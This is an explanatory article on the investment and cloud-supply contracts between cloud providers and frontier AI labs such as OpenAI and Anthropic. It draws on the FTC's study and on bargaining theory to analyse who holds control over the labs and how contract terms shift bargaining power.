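# Contracts between cloud providers and frontier AI labs, and who they put in control

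## What do cloud providers and AI labs trade with each other?

A frontier lab develops the most capable general AI models. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A cloud provider rents out computing in its data centres. The largest are Amazon, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, through Azure, and Google, through Google Cloud. Since 2019 these companies have signed agreements that are part investment and part supply contract. The cloud company invests in the lab, the lab promises to spend heavily on that company's cloud, and the cloud company receives shares, a cut of revenue, and rights to use or sell the lab's models. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their purpose as developing AI for the benefit of humanity. A cloud company that could overrule a lab's board, or make it very expensive for the board to refuse a request,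 would have a say in how the lab pursues that purpose.

The companies keep most of these contracts confidential, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained some of them. Its report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the fullest account of what they contain. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to supply their agreements, papers explaining the strategy behind them, and material on governance rights and competition. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships that Amazon and Google have with Anthropic.

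The study's great strength is that staff could therefore read what executives had written for each other rather than for the press. It is much weaker on who did what, because staff blacked out names and amounts to protect trade secrets. Many findings concern "at least one partnership" that a reader cannot identify. The investment totals come from press coverage and company announcements, not from the confidential files. The companies' submissions stop in September 2024, so the study predates most of the terms now in force. As a staff document, it does not necessarily reflect the commissioners' views. It does not assess whether anyone broke the law, and staff did not gather the evidence from rivals and customers that a full competition analysis would need.

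### Why each side wants the other

Engineers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations in parallel on specialised chips, adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called the model weights, until the outputs are good. Answering users, which engineers call inference, takes further calculation on similar chips. The chips and data-centre capacity used for both are usually called "compute". A lab pays for training before the model brings in any revenue, and its inference bill grows with every new user. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud company told FTC staff that the quality of results depended mostly on how much compute a developer could use.

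*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about two dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, those costs were roughly $9 billion, or 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue. The ratio improved because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had ordered in advance.

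An AI data centre needs land, permits, power, cooling and fast networking as well as chips, and the established cloud companies build on a scale no lab can match from its own income. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in its fiscal year to June 2026, up from $64.6 billion the year before. Labs can still try to own data centres, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic now plans to set up some of its own.

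The cloud companies' motives are more mixed. A lab is an exceptionally large customer, and one provider listed the size of the likely cloud order first among its reasons for the partnership. A lab's requirements also show what other customers may want later. FTC staff quote a provider that called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own AI chips, and a lab that trains on those chips helps improve them. At least one provider also wanted to make sure that a leading lab was not training only on a competitor's chips.

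All three cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so they compete with the labs they finance. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. Executives at one company agreed that paying for both a partner and an equivalent in-house effort made little sense. These are different plans, and a lab would want to know which one its investor had in mind.

### The exchange, step by step

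The cloud provider first invests in the lab, either in cash or in credit that the lab can spend only on that provider's cloud. By the time FTC staff wrote their report, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google had invested $2.55 billion in it.

In return, the lab makes a purchase commitment, a promise to buy a stated amount of cloud services over a period. It can use the services for training, inference or data storage. The price is often favourable. Staff saw discounts for partner labs that were significantly larger than some the providers advertise, but could not tell how these compared with discounts that other big customers negotiate privately.

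The investor also receives shares in the lab, which carry no votes in Amazon's and Google's case, and usually a percentage of the lab's revenue, called a revenue share. This can include revenue from the lab's own API, which other companies pay to use so that their software can send requests to a model. Microsoft and OpenAI used to pay each other a revenue share. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, but OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap.

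Some partnerships include an IP licence, which lets the investor use the lab's models, code or methods without owning them. At least one partnership also provided for employees of one company to work inside the other, and a respondent called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical know-how.

Distribution is the last part of the trade. Each cloud company runs a marketplace, such as Amazon's Bedrock, where business customers can rent models from several developers. The provider gets a stronger catalogue, and the lab reaches companies that already have an account with that cloud. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

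### Circular spending

FTC staff call it "circular spending" when a cloud provider invests in an AI lab and the money returns to the provider as cloud revenue. In the clearest case, a September 2023 contract reportedly required Anthropic to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, the same amount as Amazon's initial investment in the company. Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud services. Public reports described OpenAI's spending commitment only as "billions".

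Suppose, using invented numbers, that Amazon invests $4 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it all on Amazon's cloud, and each dollar of cloud service costs Amazon 60 cents to provide. Amazon gets its $4 billion back in sales and spends $2.4 billion delivering the service, so it has paid a net $2.4 billion for shares priced at $4 billion. Amazon saves money this way only if it could not have sold the same capacity to somebody else. If other customers would have bought it at the same price, Amazon gave up $4 billion in sales to serve Anthropic, and the shares cost it the full $4 billion.

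The sales are still real, since the lab would have had to buy compute from someone, though the arrangement makes investment and supply hard to judge separately. At least one cloud company has said publicly that different teams decide on the two, but the internal documents suggest that several respondents saw them as linked.

The provider has a second protection. It risks both its shares in the lab and the money it spends on servers and buildings in reliance on the lab's promise. If the lab fails, the shares may be worthless, but the servers will still work. One provider reasoned that even in the unlikely event of a default, it would recover its capital spending because it could "resell to others or consume internally" the capacity it had built. This was a sensible view when the companies answered the FTC, because capacity was scarce. Developers had reported waiting several months for AI chips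 in late 2023, and Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity.

The argument has two weak points. First, a large lab is most likely to default when demand for AI has fallen short of expectations everywhere, so the provider would have to find new customers during a glut of computing capacity. Second, hardware can be tailored to its first user. Microsoft designed a supercomputer, announced in 2020, specifically to train OpenAI's models, and FTC staff thought other developers might find it harder to adapt their models to the machine. Scarcity makes servers easy to resell, but it also largely eliminates the provider's other protection, the circular saving.

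The sums have since grown beyond the pattern the FTC described. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $276.2 billion with three cloud providers: $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to its IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver it. By EconoTimes' count, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, about a sixth of what Anthropic must spend on AWS. The gap is wider at OpenAI, which contracted in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025).

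An investor's own money cannot cover bills of that size, so most of the payment has to come from the lab's customers or from other investors and lenders. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's cloud bills are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. In 2023, a provider could reasonably worry about whether a start-up would repay it. By 2026, the lab bore more of the risk from a fall in demand than the provider did, at least while the lab stayed solvent.

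### Three meanings of control

People who say that Microsoft "controls" OpenAI, or that Amazon "controls" Anthropic, may mean any of three things.

Formal control is the legal power to make a company's decisions, including replacing its management, through votes, board appointments or ownership. A contractual right entitles its holder only to one particular thing, which a court can enforce. In at least one of the partnerships that FTC staff examined, the lab could not release a new model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud. A clause like that affects the release date but gives the partner no votes. Practical leverage is the ability to change another party's decision through what one can give, withhold or do instead. It may or may not rest on a contract. For example, a cloud provider that is slow to offer more servers next year has leverage over a lab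 that needs them, even if the provider has met all its contractual obligations.

Anthropic's cloud investors have almost no formal control over the company, but it has promised them at least $276 billion and gets almost half its revenue through marketplaces they run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure in which strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. A trust with no financial interest in the company generally elects the majority of the board, and a company belonging to the founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters.

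Cloud providers also depend on AI labs for revenue. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026, including revenue share, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That was about 7 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the figure for the following quarter was $10 billion, or 11 percent. An estimate in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70 percent. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) found that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft.

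Such percentages measure how much business two companies do together, but they do not show which would give way in a dispute. That depends on how quickly each could replace the other and what it would lose in the meantime.

### The agreements in order

The companies have rewritten these terms so often that any claim about what each may do needs a date. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Anthropic's deals from November 2025 and two from April 2026. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google's April 2026 investment pledge. The investor site inter.capital describes a computing contract between Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

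| Date | Parties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft, OpenAI | First partnership; Azure becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud |
| 2021 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Further Microsoft investment |
| January 2023 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Extended partnership |
| September 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic | First investment and AWS spending commitment |
| October 2023 | Google, Anthropic | Investment of up to $2 billion, after $550 million earlier in the year |
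| November 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic | Further $4 billion; AWS becomes primary training partner |
| January 2025 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Right of first refusal on new capacity replaces exclusive supply |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, OpenAI | New definitive agreement, alongside OpenAI's recapitalisation |
| November 2025 | Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic | Investments of up to $15 billion; $30 billion Azure commitment |
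| April 6, 2026 | Google, Broadcom, Anthropic | Agreement on Google's TPU chips |
| April 20, 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic | $5 billion at once, up to $20 billion more on milestones |
| April 2026 | Google, Anthropic | Investment of up to $40 billion, most of it dependent on milestones |
| April 27, 2026 | Microsoft, OpenAI | Amended agreement |
| 2026 | SpaceX, Anthropic | Computing contract worth up to $45 billion |

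## How do contract terms change bargaining power?

After signing a contract, a cloud provider and a lab soon negotiate again over prices, extra chips, or whether a licence covers a new kind of model. The existing terms affect these talks mainly by changing what each company would have if the talks failed, which economists call its disagreement payoff. A company with a better disagreement payoff needs the deal less and can ask for more.

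### Splitting the gain

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) worked out how two people would divide the gains from cooperating. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully aware of what the other wants. He measured each person's gain against what they would have without cooperating, and set three conditions for a solution. The two never settle for one outcome when another would be better for both. If their positions are identical, they gain equally. And if they would choose a certain agreement from a set of options, they would still choose it after some of the other options were removed.

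Only one rule meets all three conditions: pick the agreement that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. When the two can pay each other in money, this usually means an equal profit for each. If a deal creates a gain of 70, splitting it 35 and 35 gives a product of 1,225, while 40 and 30 gives only 1,200. So each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the deal adds:

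lab's share = lab's disagreement payoff + ½ × (joint value − lab's disagreement payoff − cloud's disagreement payoff)

The cloud provider's share follows the same formula with the roles swapped. One intuition for the even split, from the Indiana University economist Rasmusen, is that whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

Suppose a hypothetical deal is worth 100 to a lab and a cloud provider together. Without it, the lab could earn 20 by working with a smaller supplier, and the cloud provider could earn 10 by renting its servers to others. The deal adds 70, which they split equally. Each side gains 35, so the lab gets 55 and the cloud provider gets 45.

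Now suppose that an earlier contract gave the cloud provider a licence to use the lab's models, and that this raises the provider's disagreement payoff to 40. The deal is still worth 100, but that is now only 40 more than the two could earn apart. The lab gets 40 and the cloud provider gets 60. The licence has reduced the lab's share by 15, even if the provider never uses it. If the lab has also promised to work exclusively with this provider, its own disagreement payoff might fall to 5, and its share to 32.5.

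| Situation | Lab's disagreement payoff | Cloud's disagreement payoff | Lab's share | Cloud's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | 20 | 10 | 55 | 45 |
| Cloud has a licence | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Licence and exclusivity | 5 | 40 | 32.5 | 67.5 |
| Licence, but the lab doubts its value | 20 | 25 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

A company gains half a point in the split for each point it adds to its own disagreement payoff or takes off the other company's. A cloud provider can therefore gain as much by restricting the lab as by improving its own alternatives. A lab that anticipated this would want at least 15 up front for the licence. Whether it could get that much depends on how many cloud providers were competing for it when it signed. A lab that cannot otherwise afford its next training run may sensibly sell some future bargaining power to pay for it.

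In the table's last row, the lab thinks the cloud provider is equally likely to earn 40 or 10 without it. The average is 25, which gives the lab 47.5 and the cloud provider 52.5. This goes beyond Nash's model, because he assumed that each side knows the other's position. A cloud provider that knows its alternative is worth 40 may hold out for 60 while the lab refuses to give it more than 52.5, and the talks could fail even though both would gain from a deal.

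### When a threat to leave changes nothing

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models the haggling that Nash left out. The two sides take turns making offers, and settle either because delay makes a deal worth less to them or because the talks might break down. When those pressures are very small, the outcome is close to Nash's, as long as the economist has chosen the right disagreement payoff.

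*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) distinguishes between what a party gets while talks continue, what it gets if an outside event ends them, and what it gets by walking out and taking the best deal available elsewhere. The last is called an outside option, and it changes the terms only if it is better than the share already on offer.

Suppose that neither company earns anything from the other during a dispute, and that both are equally patient. They then split the 100 evenly. If the cloud provider threatens to leave for an alternative worth 40, the lab can ignore the threat, because the cloud provider would be giving up 50. An exclusivity clause that cuts the lab's outside option from 20 to 5 doesn't change the split either. If the cloud provider's alternative is worth 60, however, the lab has to match it and keeps 40. The cloud provider's 60 is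 still less than the 70 it would have received under the equal-split formula with the lab's outside option at 20.

A licence that is worth 40 to the cloud provider may cost the lab 15 or nothing, depending on what the provider must do to get the 40. If the provider can keep selling the lab's existing models during a dispute, it earns the money while the dispute lasts, and the equal-split formula is a fair guide. If it must abandon the partnership, hire its own researchers and build a replacement, the 40 is an outside option. A real licence may provide both some income during a dispute and some outside option.

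The outside-option result has limits. If talks might collapse for reasons that neither company controls, such as the departure of key staff, what each would have after a collapse matters even if neither would choose it. When that risk is a much stronger reason to settle than delay is, the companies again split the gains equally, measured from what each would have after a collapse. The result also assumes that a company can walk out only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues cite work by the economist Avner Shaked in which parties can make a final offer and hang up, and a threat to leave works only sometimes.

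The experimental evidence for the prediction is encouraging but limited. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that it performed well against the older practice of treating every outside option as a disagreement payoff. An outside option can also hurt the party that has it. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren) studies a seller who does not know how much a buyer would pay. Buyers who would pay little normally show this by waiting. If the seller may leave for another market, waiting becomes harder to use as a signal, buyers who would pay more no longer accept high prices immediately, and the seller earns less.

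Bargaining power also depends on patience. In the simplest version of the model, if a delayed deal loses value twice as fast for the lab as for the cloud provider, the lab gets only a third of the gain. A large purchase commitment could put a lab in this position, because it must keep paying for the capacity it receives while the talks continue.

*Disagreement Points in Wage Bargaining* (Barth, 1991) studies a union that can afford to strike for only a limited time. Within a certain range, the wage is a weighted average of what the union would win if it could strike forever and what its members could earn elsewhere. The sooner the strike fund runs out, the closer the wage is to what members could earn elsewhere. A lab might be in the same position if its existing models would earn money for a while and then become outdated. If the lab would win 70 of the 100 with permanent earnings, and could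 get 60 by leaving, it should expect between 60 and 70.

### Hold-up

A company also loses bargaining power once it has spent money on something that is worth much less with any other trading partner. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press that costs its owner $4,000 a day in fixed costs and $1,500 a day to run. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, so the owner breaks even. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then plead hard times and push the price down to just above $3,500, because the owner has no better offer. This tactic, called hold-up, could cost the owner almost $2,000 a day.

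The press owner can also exploit the newspaper. A newspaper that has to print tonight cannot find another press in time, so the owner can invent a breakdown or unexpected maintenance costs and ask for more money. Even if the contract is enforceable, a court will not act before the newspaper misses its edition. Klein and colleagues note that a threat to remove the press is therefore believable even though carrying it out would be illegal.

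A cloud provider that builds a data centre around one lab's needs is in the press owner's position, because the lab can threaten to leave the building half empty. But a lab with millions of users on one provider's servers is in the newspaper's position, and if its engineers have spent years adapting its software to that provider's chips, the lab has made a specialised investment of its own. The provider could put pressure on the lab without openly breaking the contract, by delivering new capacity late and blaming the electricity supply. The lab would struggle to prove otherwise.

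A purchase commitment protects the provider from hold-up, but it gives the lab no comparable protection unless the contract also sets delivery dates and serious penalties for missing them. Klein and colleagues describe two other remedies. The prospect of losing future business discourages both sides from cheating. One company can also own both assets, which they expect to be more common as the assets become more specialised. Companies that trust none of these remedies will invest less in specialised equipment, or pay for spare capacity they would not otherwise need.

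### Decisions that the contract does not cover

No contract can list every decision that the companies will face. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, therefore separate the specific rights that a contract grants from residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the asset's owner. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run and the contract doesn't cover it, the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

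The same rule would apply to a lab and its cloud provider. If a licence lists the lab's language models and the lab then invents a different kind of system, the lab decides who may use it. If a supply contract guarantees a number of chips but does not specify who gets the newest ones first, the cloud provider decides. The two companies can still negotiate, but the one with the residual right can refuse and keep what it has. In Grossman and Hart's model, ownership increases bargaining power only by improving what the owner gets if negotiations fail. They too assume that the parties share the gain from a new agreement equally.

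However, a cloud provider that bought the lab could not credibly promise to interfere only in decisions where it would help, because nobody can say in advance which decisions those will be. The lab's managers would expect to lose some of the benefit of their work, and would put less effort into it. This gives a cloud provider a reason to leave a lab independent even if no regulator objects to a takeover.

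Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership as the right to keep other people from using an asset. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. If a cloud company owned a lab, it could replace the chief executive and keep the researchers. With only a contract, it can either keep dealing with the whole lab or stop. Hart and Moore also distinguish control of an asset from a claim on its profits. Another firm can buy such a claim by contract, for example through non-voting shares or a revenue share.

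They illustrate the effect on investment with a yacht. A chef can learn a new cuisine at a cost of 100, and the only possible customer, a tycoon, would value it at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. The chef then expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than the cost, and does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon, expects half, or 120, and learns it. Exclusive distribution rights can put a cloud provider in the skipper's position, between the lab and its customers. The lab then has less reason to build products for those customers, even when the products would be worth more than they cost.

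### What makes a threat believable

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes two kinds of threat. In the first, one side only states what it would do anyway, such as match a competitor's price cut. In the second, it threatens to do something that would hurt both sides, such as call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. The employer has a reason to doubt the strike threat because the union would rather not carry it out.

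A negotiator can make a demand credible by making it costly to back down. Schelling describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is any higher. Once the seller knows about the bet, they must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet has to be visible to the seller and hard to undo. Schelling points out that the seller could pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Commitments in cloud contracts have the same weakness if the companies that signed them can agree to change them.

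When a cloud provider threatens to rebuild a lab's capabilities, the lab has to judge whether the provider could do it and whether it would. In the example, the provider would have 10 if it did nothing and 40 if it rebuilt, so it would want to rebuild if the talks failed for good. The lab would still be unsure whether the provider could, which depends on whether the licence covers the newest models, whether enough researchers would move, and how long the work would take. If rebuilding left the provider with less than 10, its threat would be a bluff unless it committed itself by hiring the team and buying the chips before the talks began. Even if the provider could get 40 by rebuilding, it would do better to stay while the lab is offering 50.

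Labs can use these tactics too. A negotiator is harder to push into a concession if the lab's board has forbidden it and cannot easily reverse that decision than if the negotiator merely dislikes it. A lab can also sign with a second supplier before the first has made any threat, so that a threat would come too late to stop the deal. A lab that has run out of money can sometimes benefit from its weakness, because the cloud provider may have to rescue it on generous terms if its failure would cost the provider billions in sales.

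### Employees, reputation, regulators and missions

Nash's model has two parties, but a lab's researchers can act as a third because they can leave and take their knowledge with them. Klein and colleagues recognised that an employee with rare skills can hold up an employer even after a merger, because the merger does not transfer ownership of the skills. Adding a third party makes the outcome much harder to predict. Binmore and colleagues reproduce an example of Shaked's in which three reasonably patient players could end up with any division. OpenAI's employees became such a third party in November 2023.

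Grossman and Hart treat the relationship as a single event and leave out reputation. A cloud provider that exploits one lab may deter others from signing with it, which gives it a reason for restraint. But if it expects to negotiate with many labs, it may also refuse a small concession to one because the rest would ask for the same. The theory does not determine whether reputation makes a cloud provider more or less willing to compromise.

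Regulators can change a disagreement payoff after the companies have agreed a price for it. If a competition authority blocked a cloud provider from hiring a lab's whole research team, a licence that depended on those people would lose much of its value. Regulation can also protect the weaker party. Klein and colleagues cite the economist Victor Goldberg, who argued that some government regulation helps prevent hold-up.

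A non-profit mission fits Nash's general theory better than the equal-split formula. In the general theory, people can want anything, including safety. The formula assumes that enough money can make up for any concession, but a board might prefer to close the lab rather than release a model it thinks is dangerous. Suppose the board would reject any deal it valued at less than 60, while the cloud provider could get 40 on its own. Together these use up the whole 100, so neither side gains anything by agreeing, and a slightly better alternative for the cloud provider would rule out a deal. The board's willingness to refuse a deal gives it great bargaining power over smaller demands, but only as long as the lab's staff and other investors let it keep that position.

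## What control comes with the investment?

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on a company's profits and a vote for its directors. Cloud providers that invest in frontier labs have mostly bought a claim on profits without voting rights. According to GeekWire, Michael Wetter, a corporate development executive at Microsoft, testified that Microsoft had "Zero voting rights" in OpenAI. But he also confirmed that OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its 2025 restructuring. Investors can negotiate for several rights besides votes, and these rights give them very different powers.

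| Right | What the investor can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Voting share | Elect directors and vote on matters such as mergers | A minority holder can lose every vote |
| Non-voting share | Receive a share of profits and sell the stake | No say in who runs the company |
| Convertible note | Ask for the money back as a lender, or swap the debt for shares | Brings votes only if the new shares have them |
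| Board seat | Vote on the board's decisions | A director must act for the company, not the investor |
| Observer seat | Attend board meetings and receive information | No vote |
| Veto | Block any decision on an agreed list | Cannot force a decision |
| Capped profit share | Receive profits up to a limit | Gains nothing from profits above the limit |
| Revenue share | Receive a percentage of sales, even if the lab loses money | No say in what the lab sells |
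| Staged funding | Withhold later payments if the lab misses a condition | Works only while the lab needs the money |

### A veto without a board seat

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take outside investment. According to Fortune (2025), investors were offered a limited share of the profits but no vote over management, and the non-profit's board would stay in charge. Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion.

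Microsoft and the other investors became limited partners, meaning they put money into a partnership that somebody else ran. The partnership agreement still required their approval for certain "Major Decisions." According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, these included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Each decision needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed $1 billion, 85 percent of the total, so it could approve or block a Major Decision on its own.

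GeekWire read the memo among the exhibits in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its case, so they are a slanted sample of what the companies wrote. This bias matters more for stray emails than for the approval rights, which Wetter confirmed under oath. In *Sam Altman beat Elon Musk in the AI world's biggest courtroom battle*, Tolomia (2026) reports that an advisory jury found Microsoft not liable in May 2026 and that the court agreed. Musk had accused Microsoft of helping to breach a charitable trust, so the verdict doesn't settle how much influence Microsoft had.

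A veto gives much less control than ownership. Microsoft could not use it to appoint a chief executive, order a product release or start a merger. OpenAI's board did not consult Microsoft before dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so the veto evidently did not cover that decision. But it did cover the decisions OpenAI would have to make if it outgrew its original structure, as a lab that kept needing larger investments was likely to do eventually.

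### What the veto was worth in 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to replace its capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Japanese investment company SoftBank was leading a financing round that depended on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of 2025. OpenAI could not restructure without Microsoft's approval, so Microsoft could also block SoftBank's money.

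The deadline made delay more harmful to OpenAI than to Microsoft, which kept its existing rights while the talks continued. But refusing altogether could have left OpenAI short of cash, which would have hurt Microsoft too, as OpenAI's largest investor and the seller of most of its computing. A threat to delay the change was therefore more credible than a threat to block it forever would have been.

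Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. A lower valuation favored Microsoft because it was exchanging a capped claim on profits for a percentage of the company, and a claim with a fixed maximum is a larger share of a less valuable company. A hypothetical $50 billion claim would have converted into a third of a company worth $150 billion but only 14 percent of one worth $353 billion.

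In September 2025, the companies signed a memorandum that gave Microsoft 32.5 percent of OpenAI. New shares from SoftBank's round then reduced that stake to 27 percent by the time the deal closed on October 28. At the deal's implied valuation of $500 billion for OpenAI, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what it had invested.

It's hard to say how much of this Microsoft owed to the veto. It would have received a large stake anyway, because it was giving up a claim on future profits. The same negotiation also covered cloud spending, Microsoft's licence and its right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and Microsoft gave up that right. The veto's clearest effect was that OpenAI had to settle these questions with Microsoft before it could restructure, while it had a deadline to meet, rather than after it had the new money.

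Microsoft did not gain formal control. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that OpenAI said its non-profit would remain in control of the business, even though the non-profit now owned only a minority of the shares.

### Directors, observers and advance notice

Microsoft had no seat of its own on OpenAI's board, but FTC staff point out that one person served on both companies' boards for more than three years. That person, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, left OpenAI's board in March 2023. A director of two companies owes a separate legal duty to each, so Hoffman could not properly use his vote at OpenAI to serve Microsoft. He could still hear OpenAI's plans and vote on them while helping to oversee Microsoft.

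After Altman's dismissal and return, Microsoft became a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. It gave up this seat in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Leaving may have made little difference to what it knew, because a spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its main partners.

FTC staff also found at least one partnership in which the cloud provider received advance notice of important decisions, and at least one in which its executives could consult with or advise the lab. Such rights let an investor object while the lab can still change its plans, but not stop the lab from going ahead. Staff noted that the companies had used these rights to varying degrees. An investor can also influence a board without a seat or a consultation clause. In November 2023, Microsoft's executives gave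 Altman their opinions of possible OpenAI directors, although they had no right to choose any.

### Profit caps and revenue shares

OpenAI capped its investors' profits in 2019 to protect the non-profit's mission. An investor near its cap would gain little from pushing the lab to earn more. Below the cap, though, an investor values an extra dollar of profit as much as it would in any other company, so the protection depends on how high the cap is.

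Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that the cap on Microsoft's return was very constraining or altruistic. In a July 2019 email, she wrote that it was "actually larger than 90% of public companies." She also expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling Azure services, which the cap did not cover, than from its capped return.

In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total investment of $13 billion. FTC staff give the same figure as the reported cap on Microsoft's profits, so it looks more like a maximum than a forecast. A footnote added a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, according to GeekWire's account of the trial. Four years of such increases would raise the cap to about $191 billion, and ten years to about $570 billion, so it would rarely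 restrict even a patient investor.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the memo's figures in court, but said the return could just as easily have been zero. This is a reasonable defence of a high cap, because investors who may lose everything want a large return if the investment succeeds. It also suggests why a lab will struggle to keep a low cap if it needs billions from investors who could put their money elsewhere. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's return.

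A revenue share works differently, because the lab must pay it even when it makes no profit. OpenAI agreed to pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. Suppose OpenAI could sell a service for $100 that costs $85 to provide. It would make $15 without the revenue share, but loses $5 after paying Microsoft $20. OpenAI therefore has a reason to raise the price or drop the service, even though the two companies together would gain from selling it. Microsoft, meanwhile, benefits from sales that lose OpenAI money. The revenue share affects which products are worth selling for OpenAI, though it gives Microsoft no right to choose them.

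In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to limit these payments and end their link to artificial general intelligence. The limit is $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026), a figure that one unnamed person gave to the technology news site The Information. The site calculated that OpenAI might otherwise have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030, so the limit could save it up to $97 billion.

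If the 20 percent applied to all of OpenAI's sales, its payments would reach the $38 billion limit after $190 billion of revenue. From then on, OpenAI would keep everything it earned from an extra sale. The limit could change its decisions sooner. If OpenAI is confident of reaching the limit before the end of 2030, an extra sale today only brings forward a payment it will have to make anyway, so the $85 service becomes worth selling again.

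### Money in instalments

An investor that pays everything at once has no further payments to withhold. But if the investor expects to invest again, the lab has a reason to keep it happy, whether or not a contract requires that.

In February 2021, while OpenAI was negotiating a new investment from Microsoft, Altman emailed Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet." He wrote that he wanted to make Microsoft a lot of money quickly so that it would be enthusiastic about investing again soon. The companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion the next month.

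Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people inside the company cited most was a $100 million revenue target. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said OpenAI had to reach it to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati testified that Altman called the target important for "Microsoft's continued investments". OpenAI then expanded its sales team and its business with corporate customers.

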